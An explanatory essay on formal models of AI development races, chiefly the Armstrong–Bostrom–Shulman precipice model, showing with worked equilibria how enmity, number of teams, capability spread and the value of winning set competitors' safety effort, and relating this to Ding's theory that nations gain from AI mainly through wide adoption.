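# How the value of winning affects safety effort in formal models of AI races

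## Basic ideas: race models, safety effort and the prize for finishing first

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of several companies or countries competing to build a powerful AI system first. Each competitor decides how much care to take. Taking more care makes a competitor's system less likely to cause a disaster, but it takes time and money, so the competitor is more likely to lose the race. Economists, philosophers and political scientists use these models to work out how much care self-interested competitors would take and what would lead them to take more.

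The models are relevant to a current dispute about the pace of AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) identifies one obstacle, which is that a firm may refuse to hold back because it expects its competitors to carry on at full speed. The strength of that reasoning depends in part on what the rival gains by finishing first.

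### The parts of a race model

The number of players varies between models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has two players, which represent rival superpowers pursuing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has three players, all AI companies.

Each player chooses between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats this as dividing scarce resources, since a firm cannot use the same resources both to finish sooner and to make its system safe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) *Safety effort* is what a competitor gives up, in resources or speed, to prevent a disaster. The race model in *Racing to the Precipice*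 (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), called the "precipice model" from here on, represents safety effort as a number *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that the finished system is safe. Roussel and colleagues allow only two values. A state that pauses has *s* = 1, and a state that races has *s* = 0.85, so it accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They chose that figure with surveys of AI researchers in mind, but it is their judgment and has not been measured.

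Next comes a rule that turns speed into a chance of winning. Economists call it a *contest function*. The bluntest version hands victory to whoever is fastest; gentler versions leave room for luck. Roussel and colleagues use a logistic curve, which for a race between two states amounts to

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead / σ))

where exp is the exponential function, the lead includes any speed a state gains by cutting safety, and σ (sigma) sets how uncertain the result is. Take two equally able states. The lead is zero and each wins half the time. If one of them drops from *s* = 1 to *s* = 0.85 while the other stays careful, it gains a lead of 0.15. With σ at 0.1, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent; with σ at 0.2, it rises only to 68 percent. How strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning is the *decisiveness* of the contest, and the more decisive the contest, the more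 a player gains by cutting the same corner.

(Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. In the formula, though, the two states' chances always add up to one, so somebody always wins. It seems more accurate to read σ as luck in who gets there first.)

In a model where everyone chooses once, the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's value. Models that follow a race through time instead use a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the chance of disaster in that year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if disaster has not already occurred.

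### Three outcomes and one ratio

The last part of a race model is the payoffs. For each player, the race can end in three ways: the player wins and the system is safe, a rival wins and the system is safe, or there is a disaster. Players in these models maximize expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The units are therefore arbitrary, so we can set the player's own safe win to 1 and a disaster to 0. The only payoff left to choose is the value of a rival's safe win, which falls between them.

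Armstrong and colleagues set the value of seeing a rival win safely at 1 − *e*, where winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. They call *e* *enmity*. It is the gap in value between winning and seeing a rival win safely, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. At *e* = 0 a player does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as disaster. A company on good terms with its competitor can still have high enmity if the winner takes nearly all the money.

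Roussel and colleagues use a different scale, on which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*. The gap between winning and losing safely is therefore *W*, and the gap between winning and disaster is 1 + *C*, so enmity is *W* / (1 + *C*). A winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with *C* = 3, for example, has an enmity of 1/4. Making the disaster worse lowers this ratio, as does making first place less valuable, and a player of this kind responds to the ratio. Allowing *C* above 1, so that a disaster is worse than winning is good, is therefore less of a departure from the precipice model than Roussel and colleagues suggest.

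### Nash equilibrium, with numbers

Modelers predict what the players will do by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

In this small example, two equally able competitors, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. A careful winner always builds a safe system, and a hasty winner causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is hasty, it wins 80 percent of the time (close to the 82 percent above). A safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 0.2, a number invented for this example. Each cell gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

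| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.34, 0.72 |
| **A hasty** | 0.72, 0.34 | 0.51, 0.51 |

The arithmetic goes as follows:

- Both careful: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 for each.
- Only A hasty: A wins safely in 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 of cases, and B wins safely in 0.20 of them. A gets 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.72. B gets 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.336, which rounds to 0.34.
- Both hasty: the same 0.60 as before, but only 85 percent of the time, so 0.51.

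If both competitors are careful, A can raise its payoff from 0.60 to 0.72 by hurrying, so mutual care is not an equilibrium. If B hurries, A still does better by hurrying (0.51 against 0.34). The same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where both hurry. Each runs the 15 percent risk, neither gains ground on the other, and both are worse off than if they had both been careful.

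If a rival's safe win is instead worth 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, care yields 0.95 against a careful rival, and haste yields 0.68 + 0.18 = 0.86. Against a hasty rival, care yields 0.20 + 0.612 = 0.812 and haste yields 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075. Care is now the better reply in both cases, though only by 0.0045 in the second, so the equilibrium changes to mutual care.

In between, for example at 0.8, care is the better reply to care (0.90 against 0.84), but haste is the better reply to haste (0.765 against 0.744). Mutual care and mutual haste are then both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each competitor expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues find a similar region in their model and label it "Trust".

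### From patent races to AI races

Economists were modeling races for a prize decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Their usual case was a patent race, where the first inventor collects the prize and the others get little or nothing. In *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms each make a single investment that determines their rate of discovery, and the first to discover wins. A firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. Each firm invests until one more dollar would add only a dollar of expected prize, so a larger prize justifies more research. The firms also invest more than is best for them as a group, because part of each firm's gain from hurrying comes from lowering its rivals' chances, and it ignores their loss. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise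 found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society, and that a market may produce "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking".

That last phrase seems odd next to the AI literature, where the concern is too much risk. In patent race models, risk means the chance that a research project will fail. Excess speed in a patent race wastes money and duplicates laboratories, but the world still gets the invention, and sooner than it otherwise would.

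AI race models keep the prize from patent race models and add a danger that the race itself creates. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their model from the patent literature because research in their model produces a hazard of disaster that both firms share. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues used a firm's "hazard rate" to mean the rate of discovery it was paying for. The AI models apply the same mathematics to the risk of disaster.

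### The question, and what a model can settle

In each of these models, the modeler has to assign a number to the value of finishing first, and for a nation it isn't obvious what that number should be. RAND, the American policy research institute, treats the race to develop AGI and the race to adopt AI at scale across the economy as separate contests. According to the diffusion theory of national advantage, countries gain from a general-purpose technology (one that, like electricity, improves many sectors and brings benefits through wide use) mainly by spreading it through their economies, regardless of who built it first.

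If that is right about AI, a rival's safe win is worth nearly as much to a nation as its own, and the number in the example moves from 0.2 towards 0.9. Do the models then predict more safety effort, and does that prediction hold when their other assumptions change? Those assumptions include how much the competitors know about each other, whether a disaster ruins everyone or only the competitor that cut safety, whether a small lead decides the race or hardly matters, and whether rivals can see each other's moves and respond. It also matters whose gains drive the choice, since a company racing for profit may care very little about how its country fares from wide adoption.

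A model can establish only what follows from its assumptions. The table above proves that two competitors who both dread a disaster can each have good reason to be hasty, even if neither is reckless or misinformed. It doesn't show that any real government faces those payoffs, or that the true risk is anywhere near 15 percent. An equilibrium isn't a forecast either, because there can be two of them, as in the range around 0.8, and the payoffs don't determine which one the players will reach.

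The modelers mostly acknowledge these limits. Gan describes the numbers in his baseline as a scenario, not as estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or the risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues list simplifications that might change their results: there are only two states, each chooses only once, each acts as a single decision-maker despite its parties and elections, and the race stops as soon as one wins.

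The assumptions have to be tested against evidence, and good evidence about races takes a lot of work to get. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, built a model of scientists competing to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so in the model scientists rush those projects and do them worst. They then tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of large biological molecules, with objective quality scores for every entry. They ranked structures by how many citations one could have predicted in advance. Structures at the 90th percentile were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

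Promising structures might be harder to solve, which would produce the same pattern without any racing. So Hill and Stein looked separately at federally funded groups that were set up to map a wide variety of structures and cared less about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among these groups, as expected if competition is the cause. They also ran a survey experiment, in which researchers expected to work faster and make fewer quality checks when told that a project was very competitive.

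This evidence is decent support for the basic mechanism, in a field where rushed work leads to someone later repeating an experiment, which costs about $120,000. It depended on an archive of finished races, a way to estimate the prize beforehand and an agreed measure of quality. The AI models describe a race that may finish only once, and there are no past records from which to estimate their most important quantity, the chance that the winning system is safe.

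## The case that a larger prize makes competitors less careful

Opponents of an AI race commonly argue that competitors will accept more danger as the value of finishing first rises. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the argument to the United States and China. If both place enormous value on reaching superintelligence first, the world will probably have less time to work out how to make such a system pursue the goals people intend, and the race will pull time and money away from safety research. Rendall and colleagues think otherwise responsible governments could also cut corners if they believe the winner could turn a technical lead into lasting dominance. The paper quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who can't accept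 lagging behind a rival might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

Some political leaders describe the prize in these terms. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's similar claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

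In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage as part of racing. They don't accept that racing is the sensible choice for each side, arguing that its advocates may overestimate the gains and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the precipice model, Armstrong and colleagues set this dispute aside by taking the competitors' valuations as given, right or wrong, and work out how much safety effort follows from them.

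Gan cites the model for the result that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. In the model, a bigger prize weakens safety only if it changes the payoffs in a particular way.

### The precipice model in full

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has an ability *c*, one number that stands for its talent, money and other resources. Chance sets each team's ability independently, and every value between 0 and µ (mu) is equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety effort *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is

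score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score builds its system first. The winner's *s* is the chance that this system is safe, and a disaster ruins every team. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − *e* and a disaster 0.

Because safety is subtracted from ability, each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. A team that raises *s* from 0.6 to 0.7 loses a tenth of a point, just as if it were a tenth of a point less able. How much that matters depends on µ, the capability spread. If µ is 10, two teams differ in ability by 3.3 points on average. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so doing so rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, a team that takes slightly less care than its rivals is almost sure to beat them.

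Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's ability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The derivation below covers the first case, in which teams don't know even their own ability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues considered this close to the real state of AI research, because organizations knew what people and resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

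### How much safety each team chooses

All the teams are in the same position, so we look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, suppose one team cuts its safety effort by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at *s*.

1. The cut raises the team's score by ε, which has the same effect as ε more ability. A team with ability 0 has no chance of winning, and a team with ability µ is certain to win. On average, each extra unit of ability therefore adds 1/µ to the chance of winning, and the cut adds ε/µ. This average is the same for any number of rivals.
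2. When the cut turns a loss into a win, the team gets *s* × 1 instead of *s* × (1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε*se*/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In those cases its system is now safe with probability *s* − ε instead of *s*, so the expected cost of the cut is ε/*n*.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost. Setting ε*se*/µ = ε/*n* and solving for *s* gives

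*s* = µ / (*en*)

The steps omit ε² terms, which are negligible when ε is tiny. If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, even a team at full safety would lose more than it gained by cutting safety, so every team chooses *s* = 1.

Step 2 also explains why the teams don't cut their safety to zero. As *s* falls, a win is worth less because the winner's system is more likely to cause a disaster. At some point, a higher chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk.

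With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.8, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = 1/(0.8 × 2) = 0.625. If both teams instead choose 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54. A team that drops to 0.8 raises its chance of winning to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.549, so it has a reason to be less careful. When both are at 0.625, each has an expected payoff of 0.375. A team that then lowers its safety level by 0.1 gets only 0.363, and one that raises it by 0.1 gets 0.368. Neither team gains by changing its level alone, so both accept a 37.5 percent chance of disaster, although each would have an expected payoff of 0.6 if both took full care.

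### Enmity, the number of teams and the capability spread

Lower enmity reduces the risk in the model, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Their slogan is "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." In the example, lowering *e* from 0.8 to 0.5 raises both teams' safety level *s* from 0.625 to its maximum of 1. Lowering *e* further has no effect. Teams reach full safety at *e* = µ/*n*, which is 0.5 for two teams with µ = 1, so enmities of 0.1 and 0.4 lead to the same behavior.

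Adding teams raises the danger when no team knows its own or its rivals' ability. With *e* at 0.8, going from two teams to five lowers *s* from 0.625 to 0.25. (Armstrong and colleagues report one exception, for teams that know only their own ability.) Having more rivals reduces the loss a team expects from cutting corners but not the gain, ε*se*/µ, which doesn't depend on *n*. A team with four equal rivals wins only a fifth of the time, and its carelessness has no effect when it loses, so it has less reason to be careful. Merging teams affects both the gain and the expected loss, since it turns rivals into partners and reduces *n*.

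A wider spread in capability (µ) makes the race safer, because a team can't make up for a large gap in ability by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, but they suggest steering research toward approaches in which skipping precautions gains a team little speed.

The equilibrium depends on the enmity (*e*), the number of teams (*n*) and the capability spread (µ) only through µ/(*en*). Below the cap, halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as halving the number of teams or doubling the capability spread.

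### What counts as the prize

The formula *s* = µ/(*en*) contains no term for the size of the prize because Armstrong and colleagues set the payoff for a safe win to 1 and for a disaster to 0. To find the effect of a larger prize, we have to put the raw payoffs back. Their paper doesn't include this step, but it takes only a small change to the derivation.

Let a safe win be worth *W*, a rival's safe win *V* and a disaster *D*. When the cut turns a loss into a win, the team now gains *s*(*W* − *V*), since a disaster is equally bad whoever causes it. When the team would have won anyway, each unit of safety it gives up costs *W* − *D*. The two sides of step 4 become

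ε*s*(*W* − *V*)/µ = ε(*W* − *D*)/*n*

so *s* = µ(*W* − *D*) / (*n*(*W* − *V*)). This is the same formula as before, with

*e* = (*W* − *V*) / (*W* − *D*)

Multiplying all three payoffs by ten multiplies both sides of the equation by ten, so *s* depends only on the ratios between the payoffs. A trillion-dollar race is no more dangerous than a million-dollar race if the loser's share and the cost of disaster have grown in proportion to the prize.

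"A larger prize" can mean several things, and they have different effects. The numbers in this table are invented. The starting point is *W* = 100, *V* = 20 and *D* = −100, and in every other row *W* is 1,000. The last column assumes two teams and µ = 1.

| What grows | *W* | *V* | *D* | *e* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 100 | 20 | −100 | 0.40 | 1 |
| All three payoffs, tenfold | 1,000 | 200 | −1,000 | 0.40 | 1 |
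| Own win and rival's win, tenfold | 1,000 | 200 | −100 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Own win only | 1,000 | 20 | −100 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Own win and rival's win, by 900 each | 1,000 | 920 | −100 | 0.07 | 1 |

In the last row the prize is as large as in the two rows above it, yet enmity falls almost to zero, because the loser receives the extra 900 too. (This is the case that matters if nations gain from AI mainly by adopting it widely.)

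The ranking of the outcomes isn't enough to predict behavior either. In every row, a team prefers winning to a rival's win, and a rival's win to a disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to put little weight on the numbers in their payoff tables beyond their order. That is reasonable advice for comparing different people's views of a race, but this ranking is compatible with any enmity between 0 and 1, so a team that holds it might take full care or very little.

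Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same property of the model to design a policy. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits. Bova and colleagues show that this promise lowers the value of the prize to winner and losers alike, which has no effect on behavior. It also narrows the gap between winning and losing, which lowers the effective enmity.

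Their formulas apply to the two teams above, with *e* = 0.8 and µ = 1. Suppose both promise to give half the prize to causes they value at 60 percent of having the money themselves. A safe win is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and a rival's safe win is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Enmity falls to (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5, and both teams choose full safety. Each now expects a payoff of (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, up from 0.375. In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and each has to believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with profits that large might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to enforce its promise.

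### When a bigger prize does increase risk-taking

The usual argument assumes, often without stating it, that the prize can grow while the cost of a disaster stays the same. Suppose that a disaster costs a fixed amount *L*, so *D* = −*L*. Suppose also that a competitor receives a fraction φ (phi) of the prize only if it finishes first, and keeps the remaining 1 − φ even if a rival wins safely. This fraction φ is the *priority share*. Then *V* = (1 − φ)*W*, and

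- *W* − *V* = *W* − (1 − φ)*W* = φ*W*
- *W* − *D* = *W* + *L*
- *e* = φ*W* / (*W* + *L*)

Enmity now rises with *W*. When the prize is small compared with *L*, fear of disaster dominates and *e* is close to 0. When the prize is very large, *L* hardly matters and *e* approaches φ. The next table uses φ = 0.8, *L* = 100 and µ = 1.

| *W* | *e* | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
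|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 31% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 37% | 75% |

Under these assumptions, a larger prize can make competitors much less careful. With two teams, a prize of 100 leads to full safety, while a prize of 1,000 leads to a 31 percent chance of disaster. But two teams take full care at any prize below about 167, and raising the prize from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only about 6 percentage points to the risk. Enmity is half of φ when *W* = *L* and never exceeds φ, however large the prize.

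The size of the prize relative to what a disaster would destroy therefore matters a great deal. With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 100, winning is worth ten times everything the competitor would lose. A government seems unlikely to value AI leadership at ten times the survival of its population. If *L* is also 1,000, *e* returns to 0.40 and two teams take full care. A company, however, may have little to lose beyond the business itself. Bova and colleagues mention a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology. Every company then loses the prize and not much else, so *L* is close to 0 and *e* equals φ whatever the size of the prize. Such a company is about as careless as it can be for a given φ, but a larger prize doesn't make it more careless.

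Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the precipice model to two states and add luck to the contest. They find the same role for the cost of disaster, with the expected safety of a race rising or staying the same as the average cost rises. They apply this result to types of government by assuming that democracies are more averse to technological disasters than autocracies are, based on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, a democracy facing an autocracy still lowers its safety effort in response to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

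Emery-Xu and colleagues define enmity as the opportunity cost of losing, which might be high because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing endangers a state's security. They argue that states developing the next fighter jet are unlikely to take great risks with it, even against a bitter rival, because losing is only slightly worse than winning. In terms of the payoffs above, a powerful weapon in a rival's hands lowers *V* and can make it negative. With *W* = 1,000, *V* = −50 and *D* = −100, enmity is 1,050/1,100, or 0.95. The priority share is then above 1, because losing leaves a state worse off than if nobody had built the weapon. The case for expecting a dangerous race is therefore stronger for a military technology than for a commercial one that leaves the loser with something.

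Their main historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was improbable, but some of the team remained worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the government set aside some of the scientists' concerns because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and that it would presumably have accepted less risk if the rival had been Britain. This seems plausible, but the timing doesn't fit well, since Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the first test took place in July. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight. Fear of a German victory may explain why the program started and moved so fast,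 but it can't explain the risks the program took after Germany was defeated.

A larger prize could also do harm without changing enmity, by attracting more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams, *n*, in advance, but the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study crowded into the most promising projects, and investors in AI might do the same. At *e* = 0.40 and µ = 1, two teams take full care and four teams choose *s* = 0.625. If a larger prize increases the number of teams from two to four, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 37.5 percent.

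Large rewards may also make restraint harder to agree on. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a race that unfolds over time, in which the laggard can promise not to pursue one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. When the rewards for preeminence are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them meets certain conditions. This result supports the general claim in a different way, because the prize affects whether a bargain is possible and not just how much care each side takes on its own.

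### Assumptions behind the result

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and list refinements they left out, such as levels of enmity that vary between teams and a race that develops over time. Several of their assumptions could affect how much the prize matters.

Each team chooses its safety effort once, at the same time as the others, so no team can respond to a rival's slowing down by slowing down too, or punish a rival that speeds up. If teams could do these things, a careful race might be stable even at a level of enmity that makes teams rush in this model.

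The version above also assumes that the teams share the same enmity, are equally likely to have high ability, and know nothing about anyone's ability. A team that knew it was the favorite would lose more by cutting safety. The expected loss is ε times its chance of winning without the cut, so a team that expects to win 80 percent of the time would lose 0.8ε instead of ε/2.

A disaster ruins every team equally. This keeps teams somewhat careful even when they expect to lose, but much of the danger a careless team creates falls on others. If a disaster ruined only the team that caused it, a rival's carelessness would not threaten anyone else, and the value of seeing that rival win would have to be modeled differently.

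The precipice model assumes that only the winner's system can cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that safety effort falls, because each side bears less of the effect of its own choice. Their formula for states that don't know anyone's ability, including their own, matches the precipice model once luck is removed. For two states with µ = 1 and *e* = 0.8, safety effort then drops from *s* = 0.625 when only the winner's care counts to 0.375 when the loser's counts equally.

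The model caps enmity (*e*) at 1. Someone who takes "Better dead than Red" literally prefers disaster to a rival's victory, which puts *V* below *D* and *e* above 1. Armstrong and colleagues say such hatred is possible but leave it out of the model.

Finally, chance sets each team's ability, so no team can build a lead by trying harder. The model therefore leaves out one of the main arguments for racing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly because a country with a healthy lead could use some of it for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed a government that would want to use its lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also doubt that the United States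 could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. The no-information model can't settle this disagreement, because its teams never learn whether they are ahead.

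## The case that national gains from wide adoption weaken the race

In the precipice model, a prize can grow enormously without making anyone less careful, as long as the loser's payoff grows with it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a theory of economic power under which AI would be a prize of this kind, at least for nations. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions by putting new technologies to use throughout their economies, and that who had invented the technologies mattered much less.

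### How a general-purpose technology pays off

Ding told The Wire China that a general-purpose technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving for a long time, and delivers its full benefit only after those industries have changed other things to suit it. He gave an example of the last point in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). Factory owners first put electric dynamos where the central steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, which did little for productivity. The gains came when owners powered each machine separately and rearranged the whole factory.

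Work like this takes decades and happens in thousands of firms, so Ding thinks a country's supply of ordinary engineers matters more than its few great inventors. He says France produced many of the major inventions of the First Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics.

Ding opposes leading-sector theory. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a summary of the theory by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Ding compares a country in this theory to a company with a new smartphone, which it can sell to the world at monopoly prices until competitors produce their own. The company invests the profits in further growth. The two theories imply very different values for the priority share φ, the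 fraction of a nation's gain that it receives only if it finishes first. If leading-sector theory is right, φ is high because monopoly profits go to whoever is first, but if most of the gain comes from adoption, φ is low.

Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book explains how technology helped Britain gain economic leadership but doesn't fully explain why Britain became a great power. He focuses on economic power because, as he said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a country can convert it into military strength and reputation.

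### Japan and the computer

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and made key semiconductor components. Ding says Japanese productivity rose from about 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it at one point. According to leading-sector theory, economic leadership should have passed to Japan, but it never did.

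Ding's explanation is that Japanese businesses adopted computers much more slowly than American ones, especially in services. He traces this partly to a shortage of software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally, while American universities set their own courses. The United States also attracted engineers from abroad, while Japan's immigration rules kept most of them out. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom didn't come until the 1990s.

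*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book in the journal *Asia Policy*, along with his reply. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, find the Japanese case persuasive because the rival theory made a clear prediction about it that failed. David Kang of the University of Southern California is not persuaded, arguing that Japan's population was too small for its economy ever to match America's and that Japanese governments avoided reforms the country needed. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97 percent a year from 1990 to 2019.

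Ding replied that he measures power by economic size combined with efficiency, not by population. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American figure and its total output 71 percent, so he considers Japan's challenge to the United States real. This answers Kang's point about population but not his point about reform, since a country that put off reform for thirty years might have grown slowly no matter how many computers its firms bought.

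The case is also hard to apply to an AI race because the United States was already the technological leader, so its success with computers can't show how much a nation gains from a technology that a rival built first. The American rise of the late nineteenth century is better evidence. Germany was ahead in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates, but the United States still took the economic lead. Ding credits this to its wide adoption of interchangeable parts, in products from sewing machines to bicycles. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, also cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in high-income countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

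### What Ding expects from AI

Ding doesn't think any one country will have all the leading firms in a field as broad as AI. He expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and sees the contest between the United States and China as a marathon in which both have access to the main ideas. As of 2023 he thought the United States was better prepared for it. He divided the indicators in a 2020 global innovation index into those that measure a country's ability to make breakthroughs and those that measure its ability to spread them. China's average rank was close behind that of the United States on breakthroughs (13.8 to 11.9) but much further behind on spreading them (47.2 to 26.9).

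Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but is little help with the present, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding partly agrees, and usually calls AI only "potentially" the next general-purpose technology. He does offer some early evidence that it may be one, which is that patents that build on machine learning come from a wider range of technical fields than patents that build on biotechnology.

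A more serious challenge comes from people who expect AI to improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes permanent. If they are right, nearly all the gain depends on finishing first, φ is close to 1, and lessons from electricity don't apply. Ding called this fairly unlikely in a 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy*. He also doubted that a nation could use AI to disable a rival through cyberattacks, because the most important systems aren't connected to the internet and attackers need a person on site to plug something in. He gave the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, whose makers also had to build a replica of the Iranian plant. He cited research on OECD countries which found that new technologies now spread faster from one country's leading firms to another's, but more slowly from leading firms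 to the rest of their own economy, and both trends would lower φ.

He qualified his forecast by saying that he isn't a technical expert, that he reasons from three past industrial revolutions, and that people inside AI companies see things he can't. The case for a low priority share depends more on this forecast than on the evidence about Japan or electricity, and a forecast like this, made in 2025, can go out of date quickly.

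Ding does not conclude that competition over AI is harmless. In the same interview, he favored preparing for the worst cases and adopting safety measures that make sense however AI develops. In late 2024 he said that the American approach to competition was hindering work on AI accidents, which may require cooperation with China. He told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds his research, that he is studying how China achieved a strong safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. International industry associations seem to have helped by letting companies compare their safety data in private. He has also rejected the argument that American regulation would let China race ahead. When he made that point to the Senate in 2023, he believed Chinese developers of language models were years behind. By December 2024 he thought they were getting close on many measures, so the point now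 has to rest on slow adoption rather than a long American lead. He repeated the adoption argument in December 2025 on Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

### The priority share in the precipice model

Ding's theory is about economic growth and has no variable for safety effort. The precipice model has one, and the two are easy to combine. The calculations below do not appear in Ding's work or in "Racing to the Precipice".

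If a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, a disaster destroys only the gain from AI. Enmity then equals the priority share (*e* = φ), as it did for a company with nothing to lose beyond the prize. The equilibrium formula *s* = µ/(*en*) becomes *s* = µ/(*n*φ), with a maximum of 1. Any further harm from a disaster would lower *e*, so this is the least favorable case for a given φ. The next table uses a capability spread of µ = 0.5.

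| Priority share φ | Safety level *s*, two nations | Safety level *s*, five nations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

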